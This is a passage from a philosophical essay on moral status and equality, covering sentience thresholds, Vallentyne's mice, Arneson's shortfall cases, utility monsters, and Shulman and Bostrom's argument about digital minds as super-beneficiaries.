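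Fasel objects that sentience comes in degrees. A gorilla's experiences are probably richer than a goldfish's, and perhaps more intense, so rights based on sentience would seem to come in degrees as well, both between species and among humans. Zuolo (2019), in *Misadventures of Sentience*, raises the same problem of finding a basis for equality when individuals vary in every feature that matters morally. Cochrane answers that the kinds and strengths of experience vary, but that a being either has experiences or doesn't, just as a dim light is still on. He thinks beings have rights because they are subjects of experience, and that a person of very limited intelligence is as fully a subject as a genius.

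He also replies to those who still think sentience comes in degrees. We could require a being to have interests of some specified kind, intensity or duration, and treat all beings that have them as equals. Nobody has a principled way to set the exact threshold, so the charge of arbitrariness applies here too. Insects and fetuses would be hard cases, but human equality would no longer depend on the exact threshold, because almost every human is far above any plausible one.

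Cochrane accepts that humans who have permanently lost all consciousness would have no fundamental rights of their own. He argues that this group is smaller than people assume, because brain scans suggest that some patients diagnosed as being in a permanent vegetative state are aware. The interests of families and wider social values would still limit what anyone may do to patients who are not aware.

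Equal rights of this kind are compatible with unequal stakes. Cochrane himself thinks a gorilla's interest in staying alive is often stronger than a goldfish's, because the gorilla can look further ahead. Among humans, we already accept that the young usually lose more by dying than the old but do not have a higher status.

This is a good answer to the charge that larger interests create classes of people, but it doesn't settle whom to save when only one person can live. If the size of the loss decided that, a hospital would have a reason to save a patient with many plans over a contented patient with few. Someone who finds that repugnant can hold that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, whatever they stand to lose, or that a hospital should ignore differences it can't measure fairly. Both rules accept that the stakes are unequal but limit how far we act on them.

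### Vallentyne's mice

Helping those who are worst off appears to have the opposite bias. In *Of Mice and Men* (2005), Peter Vallentyne considered what follows if mice have a capacity for welfare but very little welfare compared with humans. Since almost every mouse is worse off than almost every human, egalitarians seem committed to moving large amounts of resources from humans to mice. Vallentyne called this the problematic conclusion, and Kagan later used it as an argument against equal status. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre applies the reasoning to animals generally, including the more than 60 billion land animals in the food industry.

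A mouse with enough food and a warm nest may be unable to benefit from anything more, which would remove much of the practical demand on egalitarians to help it, but not all. Faria notes in her review of Višak that Vallentyne also considered radical enhancement. If we could someday enlarge a mouse's capacity for welfare, egalitarians might have to do so before improving the lives of people who are already much better off.

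Much depends on whether we compare amounts of welfare or shares of capacity. The figures below are invented.

| | Welfare | Capacity | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starving mouse | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Contented mouse | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Human in severe poverty | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Comfortable human | 70 | 100 | 70% |

Both mice have less welfare than the human in poverty, so if we judge by amount, they are worse off and even the contented mouse has a stronger claim to help. If we instead measure welfare as a share of capacity, the contented mouse is the best off of the four and has no claim to anyone's help. There is also no longer a reason to enhance it, because a treatment that raised its capacity to 100 and left its welfare at 8 would lower its share from 80 percent to 8 percent.

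The starving mouse comes first on both measures, but the size of its claim differs greatly between them. Raising it to the poor human's 30 percent would take 2 units of welfare. Raising it to the poor human's 30 units would take 29, which is impossible without enhancement because the mouse's capacity is only 10. Measuring equality by share therefore avoids the most extreme transfers, but it doesn't justify neglecting animals that are doing badly relative to their capacity, as a great many farmed and wild animals probably are.

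Applying the same measure to people causes trouble. McMahan proposed that justice should compensate people who fall short of what their own capacities or inborn potential made possible. Arneson thinks this gives a plausible result for a bonobo, which isn't unfortunate merely for being a bonobo, but an elitist one for humans. He imagines three young adults, whose welfare we can illustrate with numbers. The first is poor, has little talent, and can expect 30 units of welfare out of a possible 35. The second is also poor but talented, and can expect 70 out of 75. The third is rich and was brilliant until an accident left her with ordinary abilities. She could have had 100 but can now expect 70.

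By this standard, the third person is the most unfortunate, with a shortfall of 30 compared with 5 for each of the others. Justice would then require taxing the first person, who can expect 30, to help the third, who can expect 70. Arneson calls this result crazy, or at least highly counterintuitive. Measuring welfare as a share of each person's maximum doesn't avoid the result, because the third is at 70 percent and the first at about 86.

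McMahan wanted to avoid the implication that people with severe cognitive disabilities have an almost unlimited claim to resources because nothing could bring them up to the average. Arneson replies that a disability may reduce how much someone gains from a given resource, but a gain matters more if the person is badly off. Suppose a woman with a disability has 20 units of welfare and would gain 4 from a vacation, while a man has 60 and would gain 6. If we weight each gain in inverse proportion to the recipient's current welfare, hers counts for 0.2 and his for 0.1, so she should get the vacation. If she would gain only 1 unit, he should get it. Her claim is strong but limited, and its strength doesn't depend on whether she was born with the disability.

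Arneson would compare people by how well off they are and not extend the same priority to beings that aren't persons. That gives acceptable results for mice and for most humans, but it requires a line between persons and other beings, and some humans' disabilities might place them below that line. He acknowledges that this raises the Singer Problem again.

### Beings with more to gain than we have

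If a human can have more at stake than a dog, some other being might have more at stake than a human. Nozick used this possibility against utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined utility monsters, beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. A theory that tells us to maximize total welfare seems to require sacrificing everyone to them.

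The views that differ about mice also differ about monsters. Suppose we have 100 units of resources to divide between a human, who gets 1 unit of welfare from each, and a monster, which gets 9. The human's capacity for welfare is 100 units and the monster's is 900.

| Aim | Resources for human | Resources for monster | Human's welfare | Monster's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total welfare | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
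| Largest sum of square roots of welfare | 10 | 90 | 10 | 810 |
| Equal shares of capacity | 50 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Equal amounts of welfare | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

The square-root rule, a version of prioritarianism, still gives the monster nine-tenths of the resources. Only aiming for equal amounts of welfare strongly favors the human, and that aim had us working for contented mice. Filling an equal share of each being's capacity looks like a reasonable compromise here only because the monster is so efficient. If the monster got 1 unit of welfare from each unit of resources and still had a capacity of 900, equal shares would require giving it 90 of the 100 units, although it would benefit no more from each than the human would. Arneson's brilliant accident victim has the same kind of claim on a smaller scale.

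Refusing to add up losses across individuals doesn't avoid the utility monster problem either. If death would harm a monster more than it would harm any one of us, Regan's lifeboat rule would favor saving it over saving a million humans.

Enhanced humans are a less fanciful case. Douglas's *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* responds to DeGrazia, who tentatively defends the Interests Model, a unitarian view on which sentient beings differ in their stakes but not in their moral status. The rival Respect Model holds that persons have a categorically higher status than other sentient beings. DeGrazia argues that if humans' capacities gave them a higher status than animals in this way, further genetic enhancement might give some humans a higher status than the rest of us. He considers it an advantage of the Interests Model that it avoids this result.

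Douglas allows that the Interests Model may be better placed to avoid it. The title of his reply suggests a reason for caution about how much this counts in the model's favor. Unenhanced humans are judging whether anyone could rank above them, and they would lose if the answer were yes. Ouyang's worry about emperors also applies here.

The advantage is also smaller than it looks. If enhancement gave someone 500 years of rich life ahead, DeGrazia's model could favor saving her over several ordinary people, because she would have more at stake. Equal status rules out giving her headache extra weight when it is no worse than theirs. Philosophers disagree about whether enhancement could change status at all. *Weak transhumanism* reports that Allen Buchanan denies that it could raise status, while J. Gray suggests that radical enhancement could even lower it.

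In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that something like Nozick's utility monster could become real. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own welfare a "super-beneficiary", and one with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". Their argument is mainly about super-beneficiaries, so it doesn't need to give a being's welfare extra weight because of its moral status. It assumes that a suitably designed digital mind would have welfare, and they describe nine ways such minds might do better than humans.

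Several of these ways don't depend on greater cognition bringing greater welfare. Digital minds could be copied quickly and run on little energy. If the energy that supports a human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. Designers could also make minds that spend more of their time happy, or whose desires are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. It is doubtful that satisfying such easy desires is worth anything, for the same reason that Gertrude gains little by wanting to live past an age she has already reached.

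Other ways a mind could have more welfare than ours depend on disputed claims. A mind that runs a thousand times faster gets more welfare in a year only if subjective time is the right measure, as Shulman and Bostrom believe and Mogensen doubts. Stronger preferences count for more only if there is some unit for comparing them between minds. Greater knowledge, more intricate achievements and deeper friendships would add to welfare on Kagan's list of goods, but under hedonism they could add to it only indirectly.

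Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that engineers might widen the range of pleasure itself. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and a designed mind might not have that limit. Widening the range of pleasure depends on whatever makes feelings intense, which may have little to do with intelligence.

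The last route they consider is changing the size of minds. If welfare grows faster than the resources needed to build larger minds, a few giant minds would produce the most welfare. If it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny ones would. They find it a little suspicious that human-sized minds should happen to be best. The curve that kept human differences small can also favor tiny minds. On the formula c/(c + 10), a mind that scored 10,000 would have only about 10 percent more capacity for welfare than a human who scored 100, so no single giant could be much of a utility monster. But if the resources a mind needs are proportional to c, the resources for that human's mind would support 100 mouse-sized minds that scored 1 each, and their combined capacity would be ten times the human's.

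*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways of outweighing a human. One mind might have more at stake than any person has, or many minds might together have more at stake. Easy copying produces only the second result, which matters only to people who add up welfare across individuals. Višak's equality view doesn't rule out this result, because copying requires no special capacities. On her view, no digital mind could be better off at a given moment than a human can be, but a hundred contented copies could together have far more welfare than one contented human.

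Shulman and Bostrom propose considering a division in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent, rather than one that gives digital minds everything. Total welfare would be about a hundredth of a percent lower than in the best outcome. Humans might keep more than 90 percent of what they could have had, provided that digital minds create as much wealth as Shulman and Bostrom expect. They think making the arrangement last would be harder, because humans would rely on its protection while a much larger population of more capable minds outpaced them.
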